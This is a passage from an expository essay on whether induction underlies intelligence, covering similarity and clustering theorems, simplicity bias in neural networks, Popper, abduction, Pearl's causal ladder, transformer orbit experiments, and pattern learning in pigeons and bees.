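The two swans share exactly two of these properties, being white and being "white or not white". The duckling also shares exactly two with each swan, so by this count it is as similar to each swan as the swans are to each other. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* quotes Goodman's general formula, which says that any two of n things share exactly 2^(n−2) properties. Adding more birds would therefore not make any pair more similar than another. With ten birds, every pair would share 256 properties.

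One response is that "first or not white" is not a genuine property. Some philosophers accept only a limited set of properties, but Blumson argues that many versions of this restriction fail to solve the problem. For example, David Armstrong's version excludes negative and either-or properties. According to Blumson, this version implies that nothing has more than one property, so no two things resemble each other at all.

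Blumson proposes keeping all the properties but giving more weight to the more natural or important ones. To illustrate, he measures resemblance by dividing the number of properties two things share by the number that at least one of them has. With equal weights, every pair of birds scores 2/6. If "white" counts five times as much as any other property, the swans' resemblance rises to 6/10, while the duckling's resemblance to either swan falls to 2/10. But if "first or not white" gets the extra weight instead, Swan 1 and the duckling become the most similar pair.

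Nothing in the table favours one set of property weights over another. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) treated the ugly duckling and Goodman's emeralds as cases of one general theorem. "Grue" is also an either-or property, and we ignore it because we already give it very little weight.

The right weight for each feature can also depend on the purpose. The psychologist Douglas Medin and his colleagues pointed out that a zebra is more like a barber's pole than like a horse if stripes count for enough. A vet and a textile designer could reasonably weight stripes differently. People often set the weights when they decide what to measure. Fisher's irises fell into neat groups partly because someone had recorded petal size and not, say, the day of the week each flower was picked.

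### Four points on a line

Now suppose that we have settled the weights and know the distance between every two things. We still have to decide where one group ends and the next begins. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proved that this step cannot satisfy everyone either. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered three properties that seem reasonable to ask of any clustering method:

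- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same number does not change the groups, so it makes no difference whether we measure in centimetres or inches.
- **Richness:** every possible grouping is the result for some set of distances.
- **Consistency:** the groups stay the same if we move members of the same group closer together and members of different groups further apart.

A common method for grouping points at 0, 1, 5 and 6 starts with each point on its own and repeatedly joins the two groups with the smallest gap between them. It joins 0 with 1 and 5 with 6, and if it continues, it joins the two pairs across the gap of 4. Someone has to decide when it should stop, and each of three common stopping rules violates one of the requirements.

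| Stopping rule | Groups for 0, 1, 5, 6 | What we change | New groups | Requirement violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at two groups | {0, 1} and {5, 6} | Any or all of the distances | Always two | Richness |
| Stop when the next gap is over 2 | {0, 1} and {5, 6} | Multiply by ten, giving 0, 10, 50, 60 | Four single points | Scale invariance |
| Stop when the next gap is over ¾ of the largest distance | {0, 1, 5, 6} | Squeeze the points to 0.9, 1, 5, 5.1 | {0.9, 1} and {5, 5.1} | Consistency |

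The largest distance is 6 at first, so the last rule allows gaps of up to 4.5 and puts all the points in one group. Squeezing the points moves no two of them further apart, so consistency requires that they stay in one group. But squeezing also reduces the largest distance to 4.2, which lowers the limit to 3.15, so the rule no longer joins points across the gap of 4.

No rule can meet all three requirements. Richness requires that some set of distances give one group and another set give two. If we shrink the second set by a constant factor until each distance is smaller than its counterpart in the first set, scale invariance requires that the result still be two groups. But we could also reach these distances by starting from the first set and moving the members of its single group closer together, so consistency requires one group. The rule would have to give both results for the same distances,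 which is impossible.

Ackerman and Ben-David reply in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008) that consistency demands too much. Moving the members of a group closer together should not make the grouping worse, but it may make a different grouping even better. They therefore propose requirements for a score of how good a grouping is, rather than for a method that picks one. Their version of consistency requires only that such a move not worsen the original grouping's score.

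For points on a line, Ackerman and Ben-David's weakest link score divides the widest gap between neighbours inside any group by the smallest distance between groups, and lower scores are better. With points at 0, 1, 5, 6, 10 and 11, a grouping into three pairs scores 1/4, while putting the first four points together and leaving the last pair separate scores 4/4. If the last pair moves to 100 and 101, the three pairs still score 1/4, but the other grouping scores 4/94, or about 0.04, which is better. The original grouping is no worse than before, so the new consistency requirement holds. Ackerman and Ben-David prove that all three requirements are compatible in this form. They also give several different scores that meet them, so someone still has to choose a score.

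*Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) presents another solution, allowing groups within groups. After the squeeze, a method can keep the group of four and also record the two pairs inside it. Versions of Kleinberg's three requirements are then compatible, but infinitely many methods satisfy them, and no single method finds all the groups that the others do.

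However, any finite collection of these methods will agree on groups that are far enough apart, which puts an important limit on how arbitrary clustering can be. The distances themselves still depend on which features someone chose to measure and how much weight each one gets.

### Does one bias work for many subjects?

Even if every learner needs a bias, the same bias may work for many subjects. Goldblum and colleagues argue that data from very different subjects tend to have simple patterns, and that neural networks tend to be biased toward such patterns, so the same kind of network can learn many subjects. They disagree with people who use the no-free-lunch theorems, as is often done, to argue that a learner needs a different bias for each subject.

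One way to measure the simplicity of data is by how much they can be compressed. Almost all possible data are close to incompressible. The chance that a random string of bits can be shortened by 20 bits or more is at most about one in 500,000. Wolpert's theorem averages over all possible data, so it averages almost entirely over data from which nobody could learn anything.

Real data differ from random data. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on tables of labelled data and on two standard collections of small photographs, then used them to compress the labels. For most of the tables and both photograph collections, the compressed labels took up much less space than a plain list of them, even counting the size of the network. Labels decided by coin tosses could almost never be compressed this much.

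The researchers also tested whether a network's bias helps outside the subject it was designed for. They took tables of data such as flight delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a picture with one pixel per column, and trained image-recognition networks on the pictures. These networks are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which was useless here. The networks still did well on new rows, and a mathematical guarantee based on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their success.

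Language models showed a similar preference for simplicity. The researchers gave versions of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, sequences of numbers produced by formulas of different lengths. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 when i is 0, 1, 2, 3. The probability that the models gave to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it got longer, and larger models had a stronger preference for simple sequences. Even untrained networks with random connection strengths favoured repetitive sequences, much as Mingard's small networks favoured simple functions. Some of the bias therefore comes from the design of the network.

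A learner can prefer simple patterns without ruling out complicated ones. Goldblum and colleagues fitted data with a formula that could produce very complicated curves, but added a penalty that grew with the complexity of the terms it used. This formula did at least as well as a simple one when there were few data points, and as well as a complicated one without the penalty when there were many. Such a learner would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but could still switch to a more complicated rule if the next number were 58.

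This is a good reply to the no-free-lunch theorem, because it shows that the theorem averages over the wrong problems. It is limited as evidence about the world, since people tend to collect and publish data when they expect to find a pattern, and standard datasets may therefore be more orderly than the world in general. Goldblum and colleagues also acknowledge that transformers cannot carry out many simple procedures, because they do a limited amount of computation on each input. So a rule that is simple to program can still be hard for a network to learn.

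The reply does less to answer Hume and Goodman. We have observed simple patterns only in past data, and we need induction to conclude that future data will have them too. Simplicity also depends on the language we use to measure it. The researchers built their formulas from addition, multiplication and whole-number division, and a language with different basic operations would rank some sequences differently. The experiments do show that the inductive biases of neural networks, whatever their justification, suit much of the data that people care about.

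A learner also has a practical reason to expect patterns. If the world were random, every learner would be right half the time on average, so expecting patterns would do no harm on average. In an orderly world, it could help a great deal. The learner would do worse than chance only in an environment that worked against its predictions, such as a string that Putnam had built to make them fail.

### Bias, its source and its revision

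If data are never enough, a successful learner owes part of its success to its bias. Perhaps its intelligence lies in that bias, though an animal can have a very good bias and do little with it. Newly hatched goslings follow the first large moving thing they see. This bias works well because that thing is nearly always their mother, and they can learn who she is from a single example. When the zoologist Konrad Lorenz made sure that goslings saw him first, they followed him instead.

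We could give the credit to the source of the bias, as Chollet does when he says a chess program shows the intelligence of its programmers. This seems right for a program whose makers supplied every move. It works less well for goslings, because their bias came from natural selection, which most people would not call intelligent. Humans also inherited some of their biases from evolution, so if a learner got no credit for anything that depended on an inherited bias, people would get very little credit for what they learn.

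The ability to revise a bias is a better candidate for intelligence. Revising a bias differs from correcting a single answer. Suppose someone expects a staircase lamp to be on when both its switches are up, finds that it is off, and corrects their answer for that lamp. After meeting several more staircases with the same wiring, they may guess "off" for the next one after seeing only the other three settings. Those settings would have led them to guess "on" before, so experience has changed how they generalise. Data can therefore teach a learner which patterns matter, as long as the learner starts with some bias.

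Choosing between biases may take surprisingly little data. Goldblum and colleagues imagine choosing the best of 100 million models by testing them on the same 20,000 examples. They calculate a more than 99% chance that the chosen model's error rate on new examples would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on the test. This assumes that the new examples come from the same source as the test examples, so even a method for choosing biases relies on the future resembling the past.

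A learner could revise its biases forever without finding one that suits every problem. *Adaptive Agents* explains that pattern-recognition programs form only a partial order, which means two programs can each recognise patterns the other misses. But the online essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* points out that even a general intelligence would only have to do well in most environments.

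The need for a bias counts against the idea that any induction is enough for intelligence, because two learners can draw inductions from the same data and perform very differently. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that induction is the foundation of intelligence, because learners can use induction to improve their later inductions, as when someone learns from several staircases what to expect of the next one.

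## Do causes and explanations need more than induction?

Someone who has seen several staircase lamps may correctly predict how the next one will behave without knowing why. An electrician who understands the wiring can also say what would happen if someone cut one of the wires, even if nobody ever has. Several thinkers have argued that induction cannot supply this kind of knowledge, but they disagree about what is missing. The philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch say it is the guessing and criticising of theories. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the computer scientist Erik Larson say it is abduction, a separate kind of inference. The computer scientist Judea Pearl says it is information about causes that observation alone cannot provide.

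### Conjecture and criticism

Popper accepted Hume's argument that logic cannot justify the step from past to future. But he rejected Hume's view that people come to expect regularities through habits formed by repetition. In *Science as Falsification*, from his 1963 book *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper cites a report about puppies that sniffed once at a lighted cigarette and fled. That one experience was enough to make them run away a few days later when they saw a cigarette, or even white paper rolled into a tube.

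Popper also objected on logical grounds that no two events are exactly alike, so one event repeats another only from some point of view. The puppies reacted to the rolled paper as if it were another cigarette, but another animal might not have. If the puppies had got their point of view from earlier repetitions, they would have needed an earlier point of view to recognise those as repetitions, and so on without end. A learner must therefore start with some expectations. This is a good argument, but it shows only that induction needs a bias, which the ugly duckling theorem also shows.

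In Popper's alternative, scientists guess boldly and then try to prove themselves wrong. The second step needs only deduction. A single observation of Mercury's orbit can contradict Kepler's laws of planetary motion, while no number of observations can prove them. As Norton explains in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper’s Anti-inductivism*, Popper's leading idea was that evidence never gives a theory inductive support.

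Relying on a theory that has survived its tests still requires induction. Suppose one theory says that a certain kind of steel beam can always hold ten tonnes, and a rival, built like "grue", says that such beams will snap next Monday. Past tests cannot distinguish the two. An engineer who builds a bridge on the first theory is making an inductive inference from tested beams to untested ones. Popper could call the second theory contrived, but preferring one unrefuted theory to another for that reason is an inductive bias.

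Norton faults philosophers for failing to explain why scientists' inductions worked. His own explanation is that facts about a subject support the inductions people make in it. If one sample of bismuth melts at 271 °C, that is good evidence that all bismuth does, because samples of a chemical element generally melt at the same temperature. The melting point of one sample of wax is much weaker evidence about all wax, because waxes are mixtures whose composition varies.

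In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) applies Popper's ideas to AI. He imagines one of our ancestors watching someone cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling to put in it. To imitate this properly, the watcher has to guess what the groove is for. Deutsch argues that Bayesian updating can adjust existing guesses or choose between them, but cannot produce a new one. He adds that a thinking being can revise its goals. It might decide in the middle of a chess game to play for an interesting position instead of a win, which a chess program's design rules out.

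Deutsch thinks a good explanation must both agree with the data and be "hard to vary", meaning that changing its details would spoil it. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the goddess Demeter's grief for her daughter. A storyteller could substitute another god with another sorrow, and the story would account for winter equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains winter too, but it also implies that Australia has summer when Greece has winter, and changing the tilt would change what it predicts. *Applying Deutsch’s concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) treats producing such explanations as a key problem in building general intelligence.

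Deutsch's objection about new guesses does not apply to Solomonoff's ideal predictor, because its list includes every computable hypothesis from the start. But nobody can run that predictor. Real learners can consider only a tiny part of the list, so they need a way to find promising hypotheses.

### Inference to an explanation

Peirce, who wrote in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, illustrated his three kinds of inference with beans. If all the beans in a bag are white, we can deduce that a handful from it will be white. If we take out a handful and the beans are white, we can infer by induction that the rest are white too. And if we find some white beans on a table near a bag that we know holds only white beans, we can guess that they came from the bag. That guess is an abduction, an inference to a hypothesis that would explain what we observed, and it introduces an event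 that nobody saw.

Larson uses this distinction to argue against current AI in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He argues that machine learning is a form of induction, while understanding ordinary language and everyday situations takes abduction. He also argues that neither induction nor deduction can be turned into abduction, and that nobody knows how to program abduction.

One reply is that abduction is Bayesian inference over possible causes. Suppose someone wakes up to a wet street. It may have rained, a street-cleaning lorry may have passed, or a pipe may have burst. For simplicity, assume that at most one of these happened, that each would certainly wet the street, and that nothing else would. The person then notices that the roofs are dry. Let the chance of dry roofs be 2% after rain and 90% in the other two cases.

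| Explanation | Before looking outside | After seeing the wet street | After seeing the dry roofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 30% | 83% | 10% |
| Cleaning lorry | 5% | 14% | 75% |
| Burst pipe | 1% | 3% | 15% |

To get the last column, we multiply each starting probability by the chance of dry roofs, which gives 0.006, 0.045 and 0.009. We then divide each result by their total, 0.060. The lorry is the best explanation, although nobody saw or heard it, so Bayesian induction can favour a hidden cause. Larson could answer, much as Deutsch does, that the difficult part was thinking of the lorry in the first place.

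A learner can sometimes do that part too, by combining familiar pieces. In 2016, Lake and colleagues argued that people think with causal models. One of their main examples was a program that recognises handwritten characters. It explains each character as the sequence of pen strokes most likely to have produced the image. After seeing one example of an unfamiliar letter, it could pick out other examples about as well as people could. Nobody had given it a description of that letter, but the programmers had given it the idea of strokes, so its originality was limited.

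Since then, language models have found solutions to open problems in mathematics, which is hard to do without producing some new hypotheses. Larson's point that nobody can program abduction also matters less when developers train a system instead of writing its rules. "Abduction" is still a useful name for finding an explanation, but having a name for it doesn't show that learning from data can't do it.

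### Which dog starts the barking?

A post on the forum LessWrong, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, quotes Deutsch's claim that the attempt to build general intelligence had "made no progress whatever" in six decades. The post's writer objects that Bayesian networks were an important advance. These are diagrams that show how the probabilities of different things depend on one another. Pearl did much to develop them in the 1980s but came to think that probabilities alone leave out causes.

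Pearl divides questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. Suppose two neighbouring dogs, X and Y, sometimes bark at night.

- **Association:** if we hear X bark, how likely is it that Y barks too?
- **Intervention:** if we make X bark, how likely is it that Y will bark?
- **Counterfactuals:** both dogs barked last night, but would Y have barked if X had kept quiet?

Now suppose each dog barks on half of all nights, and the two do the same thing on 90% of nights. After listening for long enough, we would know these frequencies:

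| | Y silent | Y barks |
|---|---|---|
| **X silent** | 45% | 5% |
| **X barks** | 5% | 45% |

This exact table could have come from X barking at random on half the nights and Y doing the same as X 90% of the time. It could also have come from the reverse arrangement, in which Y barks at random and X copies Y. We can predict equally well from what we hear in both cases. If X barks, Y barks with probability 0.45/0.50, or 0.9.

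The difference appears when we make X bark by ringing X's doorbell, which Y cannot hear. If X sets off Y, Y will bark with probability 0.9. If Y sets off X, Y will bark with its usual probability of 0.5. A fox could also be setting off both dogs. Suppose it comes on half the nights, and each dog independently has about a 94.7% chance of barking when the fox comes and the same chance of staying silent when it doesn't. This produces the same table, and making X bark still leaves Y's probability of barking at 0.5.

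Listening for a million nights would only give us the same four percentages more precisely. A learner could know the frequencies perfectly and still not know what would happen if somebody rang the bell. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, describe a general theorem by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues that observational data almost never suffice to answer every question about interventions. This problem differs from the one that no-free-lunch theorems describe, where the learner has not yet seen some of the cases.

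Experiments, in turn, do not settle every counterfactual question. Suppose experiments show that Y barks on 90% of nights when we make X bark and on 10% when we keep X quiet. Y might copy X on nine nights out of ten and do the opposite on the tenth. Or Y might copy X on eight nights, and on the other two bark once and stay silent once regardless of what X does. Both accounts fit the experiments. If both dogs barked last night, the first account implies that Y would certainly have been silent without X, while the second implies a one in nine chance that Y would have barked anyway.

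With extra assumptions, we can sometimes infer the direction of causation without an experiment. For example, if we assume that effects come after their causes, we can listen for which dog barks first. Even then, a fox might be setting off both dogs, with X noticing it sooner. Such an assumption is another inductive bias, and we cannot tell from the data in the table whether it is true.

### Data from experiments

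Suppose we ring X's doorbell on ten nights and Y barks on nine of them. If we started with even odds that X sets off Y, the odds are now about 40 to 1 in favour. We get this by comparing how probable the result was under each hypothesis, as Solomonoff's method does with a string of digits. We needed a different kind of data to answer the question about intervention, but we could use the same kind of inference.

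Much of the data for training AI already comes from interventions. A program that learns by reward gets data from the results of its own actions. Language models learn from text that includes reports of medical trials, repair manuals and stories about people's mistakes. Such text can contain facts from Pearl's second level and arguments about his third, even though the model does not intervene in anything itself.

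Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, accept that models can acquire causal facts this way, but deny that this amounts to understanding causes. They suggest that language models that answer causal questions correctly are reciting causal knowledge from their training text, and they found that the models of the time did even this rather poorly. But people also get most of their causal knowledge from others; few of us have tested whether smoking causes cancer. A fairer test of understanding is whether a learner can work out the effects of an intervention that nobody has described to it.

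A learner may be able to pick up how to experiment as well as what experiments have found. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that systems trained only on existing data could learn strategies for discovering causes and use them once they were able to act. Explanations in the training data helped. Active learning is still likely to work better in general, according to the paper, which fits Pearl's view that observing is a poor substitute for intervening.

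Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that makes good decisions after a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor cannot try out random decisions on these patients, so to treat them well, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

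The example of the dogs shows roughly why this is true. Suppose someone has just made X bark and offers an agent a ticket that pays £1 if Y barks. The ticket is worth 90p on average if X sets off Y, and 50p if it does not. A good agent should therefore buy it at 70p only in the first case. An observer could work out the probability behind the agent's choices by changing the price and seeing where the agent stops buying. The researchers vary the mixture of interventions in their proof instead of a price, find the points where the best decision changes, and reconstruct the causal model from them. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the reconstructed model is slightly wrong.

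The theorem applies only to an agent that can cope with interventions on every variable that matters to its success, although the agent may be told what has changed. An agent that copes with fewer changes may have learned only some of the causes. The proof also covers only tasks, such as medical diagnosis, in which the agent's decision does not affect the environment it is judging.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents whose actions do change their surroundings. If an agent can reliably achieve goals that take many steps, an observer can calculate from its choices how likely each action is to have each result. For example, if an outcome has a 50% chance of following some action, and the agent does as well as possible on every goal with up to 201 steps, the calculated probability must be between 45% and 55%. An agent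 that cares only about the next step does not need a model of these probabilities. Richens and colleagues also show that adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Their proof assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot.

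These theorems support Pearl's belief that general intelligence requires causal knowledge, and they do not rule out learning it from data. They apply however an agent was trained, so if training on enough varied data produces an adaptable agent, that agent has a causal model. But as Richens and Everitt point out, no agent can learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined.

Pearl's objection is therefore the strongest of the three, and it succeeds if "induction" is read narrowly, as extending frequencies from data that the learner only watches. Such a learner cannot find out which dog starts the barking, however clever it is and however much data it has. The objection fails if induction means any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, because the nights when we rang the bell are observed cases too. Popper's argument about repetition applies only to a learner without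 any bias. Deutsch and Larson are right that real learners need a source of new hypotheses, but a learner with such a source can still use induction to choose between the hypotheses.

### Predicting planets without gravity

Even when the data contain enough information to identify a cause, a learner may predict well without finding it. In the early seventeenth century, Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's force law.

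They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

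In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, Vafa and colleagues took the network's answers for five samples of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula behind each set. It found five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, so the force did not depend on distance. When a simple method made the predictions from the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

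The test may be flawed, because positions alone cannot reveal the force on a planet much lighter than its star. Such a planet follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass, but the force on it depends on its mass. In the larger test, the researchers dealt with this by giving the network two correct forces from each system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and it still did not arrive at Newton's law. Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) mostly did badly on a smaller version of the test, although nobody told them that the numbers they had to predict were forces.

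In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. At the start of training, the network had no information about which intervals were close together, and it learned only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues gave their transformers ordinary coordinates instead. They also added small random errors to the training data so that the transformers learned to recover from their own mistakes.

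What these transformers learned depended on how many past positions they were given. A transformer given the last 100 positions represented the size and shape of the ellipse very accurately and the force less well. A transformer given only the last two represented the force almost perfectly. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

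The transformer with the longer context learned something like Kepler's ellipses and made the more accurate predictions. This is good evidence that training for better prediction does not always lead to the deeper explanation. The experiment also shows that a general-purpose network can learn Newton's forces from orbits if it has a suitable bias. But Liu and colleagues chose that bias knowing what Newton had found, and they had to know which quantities to look for inside the network.

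Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, also dispute the original result, arguing that the further training destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They left a similar network unchanged and fitted a simple formula to read the force from its internal activity. On 50 sets of orbits outside the network's training range, the readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after the further training. The law they recovered from the unchanged network was only approximate, consisting of Newton's inverse-square term plus a leftover term.

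Their result shows that information about the force was there in a convenient form, but they needed the correct forces to find it. Vafa and colleagues asked whether the network would use such information when learning a new task from a few examples. A network could contain the information without using it, so both findings may be right.

We can't tell from either result how people would do, because Vafa and colleagues did not give them the task. Kepler would presumably have failed it, because he had the ellipses but not the law of gravity, which Newton published 78 years after Kepler's first two laws. Many people get much simpler physics wrong. In a 1980 experiment, psychologists asked students to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube, and many drew it continuing to curve. Failing to find Newton's law in a list of orbits is therefore poor evidence that a learner lacks intelligence.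 Newton himself had not only orbits to work from but also falling bodies and pendulums, which people could drop, swing and measure.

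## If pigeons and bees recognise patterns, is that intelligence?

Pigeons cannot discover scientific laws such as Newton's, but they can learn to see some patterns that inexperienced people find hard. Sceptics assume that pigeons recognise patterns but have little intelligence. Sixty years of experiments leave no doubt that pigeons recognise patterns, but it is less clear how much intelligence they have, or whether the sceptics' conclusion follows.

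### Photographs and tumours

The psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland published the first experiment with photographs of people in 1964. They gave pigeons food for pecking only when a picture had people in it, and Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) recalled that the birds learned quickly. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* (Pusch, Clark and colleagues, 2022) explains that the birds' success with new pictures was the real test, because a bird could memorise the old ones. Pigeons can remember more than 1,800 images.

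That figure comes from *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers* (2015), in which Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues trained four pigeons to sort microscope images of breast tissue into benign and malignant. At each magnification, a bird learned from 12 benign and 12 malignant images. It pecked at the image, chose a blue or yellow button, and got food if the choice was right. At the lowest magnification, accuracy rose from 50% (chance) to 85% in 15 days. The researchers then mixed in new images and gave food for either answer on those, so the birds could not learn the correct answers during the test. They trained other pigeons in a similar way on mammograms (breast X-rays).

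| Task | Familiar images, first test day | New images, first test day |
|---|---|---|
| Benign or malignant tissue under the microscope | 87% | 85% |
| Mammograms with or without tiny calcium deposits | 83% | 69% |
| Benign or malignant masses in mammograms | 71% | 50% |

The first group had learned something general about how malignant tissue looks. After 80 days of training, the birds that studied masses had only memorised the pictures and had to guess at new ones. Radiologists find these masses difficult too.

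Pigeons, like other learners, have an inductive bias. Soto and Wasserman (2014), in *Mechanisms of object recognition*, describe an experiment with four buttons and photographs of two kinds of object. For each kind, one button was correct for half the photographs and another was correct for the rest. A bird that guessed would be right 25% of the time, and a bird that only recognised the kind of object would be right 50%. To do better, a bird had to remember individual photographs. The pigeons learned the kinds first, although remembering individual photographs would have earned them more food.

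Monkeys have a similar bias, and it can be very hard to unlearn. Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues (2016), in *Categorization*, report that one macaque had 15,000 chances to learn which category four odd shapes belonged to, but it kept putting them with the shapes they looked like. Such a bias usually helps in nature, because most things that look like eagles are eagles.

The pigeon's bias suits some patterns much better than others. After 49 sessions, pigeons still had not learned to tell whether a dot was inside or outside a closed curve, which most people can see at a glance.

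### Do pigeons use rules?

Turner and Wasserman analysed how 24 pigeons sorted striped discs into two categories. The discs differed only in the width and tilt of their stripes, so we can plot each one as a point on a graph, with width on the horizontal axis and tilt on the vertical. Each of four tasks divided the graph into the two categories in a different way.

In the first task, which psychologists call rule-based, four pigeons had a border that ran straight up or straight across. Only one feature mattered, so a simple rule such as "wide stripes are A" gave the right answer. In the second, called information integration, four other pigeons had a diagonal border and needed to combine width with tilt. The second map is the first one turned by 45 degrees, so the tasks are equally hard unless the learner attends to one feature at a time.

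People and macaques both learn the rule-based task much faster than the diagonal one. Smith and colleagues report that in the first 600 trials of their second task, macaques were right 90% of the time if it was rule-based and 67% if it was diagonal. Macaques have no language, so a learner does not need words to benefit from a rule.

Turner and Wasserman trained their pigeons until they were at least 85% correct on both categories in two consecutive sessions. This took an average of 4.25 sessions with a rule and 4.50 with a diagonal. With only four pigeons in each group, a modest difference could easily go undetected, but Smith and colleagues describe a similar experiment with eight pigeons in each group that also found no difference.

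The next phase provides better evidence. The researchers rotated the border by 90 degrees. Accuracy stayed high on discs that kept their old category, started well below 50% on discs that switched, and started near 50% on discs from a part of the map the birds had not seen. A learner who worked out the new rule would have improved on all the discs together. The pigeons instead relearned the map one region at a time, whether the border was straight or diagonal.

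Four more pigeons learned two straight borders and two diagonal ones at once, with a background colour to show which border applied. Their accuracy rose with distance from the border, at about the same rate for all four borders.

In the other two tasks, eight pigeons learned that discs from an inner ring on the map belonged to one category and discs from an outer ring to the other. The researchers then tested the birds on parts of the map not used in training. Accuracy was higher inside the inner ring and beyond the outer ring than on the trained rings. In the gap between the rings, where either answer was reasonable, accuracy was about 60%. Learning by similarity would produce this result, because a disc beyond the outer ring is close to outer discs the bird has seen and far from any inner ones.

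In the last task of *Resolving the associative learning paradox by category learning in pigeons*, Wasserman, Kain and O'Donoghue (2023) cut the two rings into eight pieces and divided the pieces between the categories so that looking for a rule would hinder the learner. According to the University of Iowa's *in some ways a pigeon's peck can mirror high tech* (2023), four pigeons improved from about 50% to 68%. Wasserman, who led the work, predicts that people would do badly and probably give up.

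### A pigeon described by two numbers

Turner and Wasserman then built a computer model of the pigeon. Between its input and output is a hidden layer of 400 points spread over the map, each linked to both category A and category B. A disc activates nearby points strongly and distant points weakly. The model adds up the active links to each category, and the probability of choosing A is A's share of the total.

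After each choice, the model corrects its links:

change in link = α × (target − link) × activation

The target is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the other. The model's two adjustable numbers are the learning rate, α, and the rate at which activation fades with distance. The second determines how much learning about one disc carries over to similar discs.

Suppose α is 0.2, every link starts at 0.5, and a disc from category A fully activates one point and half-activates its neighbour. The first point's link to A rises to 0.60 and its link to B falls to 0.40. The neighbour's links change half as much, to 0.55 and 0.45. If no other points were active, the model would now choose A for the same disc with a probability of 0.875/1.5, or about 58%.

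The researchers fitted the two numbers to each pigeon separately, and the model reproduced the learning curves, the region-by-region relearning and the results on untrained parts of the map. This shows that a learner can do all these tasks without rules or selective attention. Turner and Wasserman also take the fit as evidence that pigeons use only these two mechanisms, but they tried just one model. They acknowledge that other models might fit as well and that pigeons might use more sophisticated strategies in other conditions.

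The researchers also gave the model the width and tilt of each disc's stripes as numbers, while a pigeon has to extract them from what it sees. Extracting the relevant features is easy with striped discs but much harder with photographs of people or tumours. For the task with four borders, the researchers gave the model a separate set of links for each background colour. The pigeons had to learn for themselves that the colour mattered, and the model does not explain how they learned this.

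### Bees that match colours

Sameness is a relation between things, unlike a category such as "malignant", which depends on what a thing looks like. Two red discs are the same in the way that two blue ones are. In *The concepts of 'sameness' and 'difference' in an insect* (Giurfa, Zhang and Jenett, 2001), honeybees appeared to learn this relation. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) describes the design. A bee flew past a sample, such as a blue disc, at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze. It then had to choose between an arm marked with blue and an arm marked with yellow, and the sugar water was in the arm that matched the sample. The sample and the correct arm varied from visit to visit.

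After 60 trials, the bees chose correctly about 75% of the time. They did about as well when the researchers replaced the colours with vertical and horizontal stripes, which these bees had never seen in the maze. Bees that had learned with smells could match colours. Others learned to choose the arm that differed from the sample. Giurfa argues that simple association cannot explain these results, because learning to link blue with sugar would not help a bee match stripes.

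Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues (2018), in *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network*, found a simple mechanism that can learn to choose either a matching stimulus or a different one. Certain cells in a bee's brain respond less strongly to something the bee has just seen or smelled. In the model, a repeated stimulus produces only 0.7 times the activity of a new one. A second group of cells adds up this activity and fires only if the total is high, so it signals that a stimulus is new but not what it is. The bee learns to hold back when these cells fire if matching brings sugar, or to go ahead if choosing the different stimulus does. It can then apply what it has learned to any colour, pattern or smell.

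The researchers ran about 360 simulated bees, which learned at roughly the speed of real ones. When they switched off learning in the novelty pathway, the simulated bees could no longer apply what they had learned to new stimuli. The explanation also fits a limitation of real bees, which remember the sample for only about five seconds, while capuchin monkeys can judge sameness regardless of the delay.

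Bees can recognise sameness even if a feeling of familiarity explains how they do it. A person's concept of sameness must also depend on cells that do simple things. Cope and colleagues conclude that learning an abstract relation may not require a "higher" process. Bees can still do much less with the relation than people can.

### Syllables

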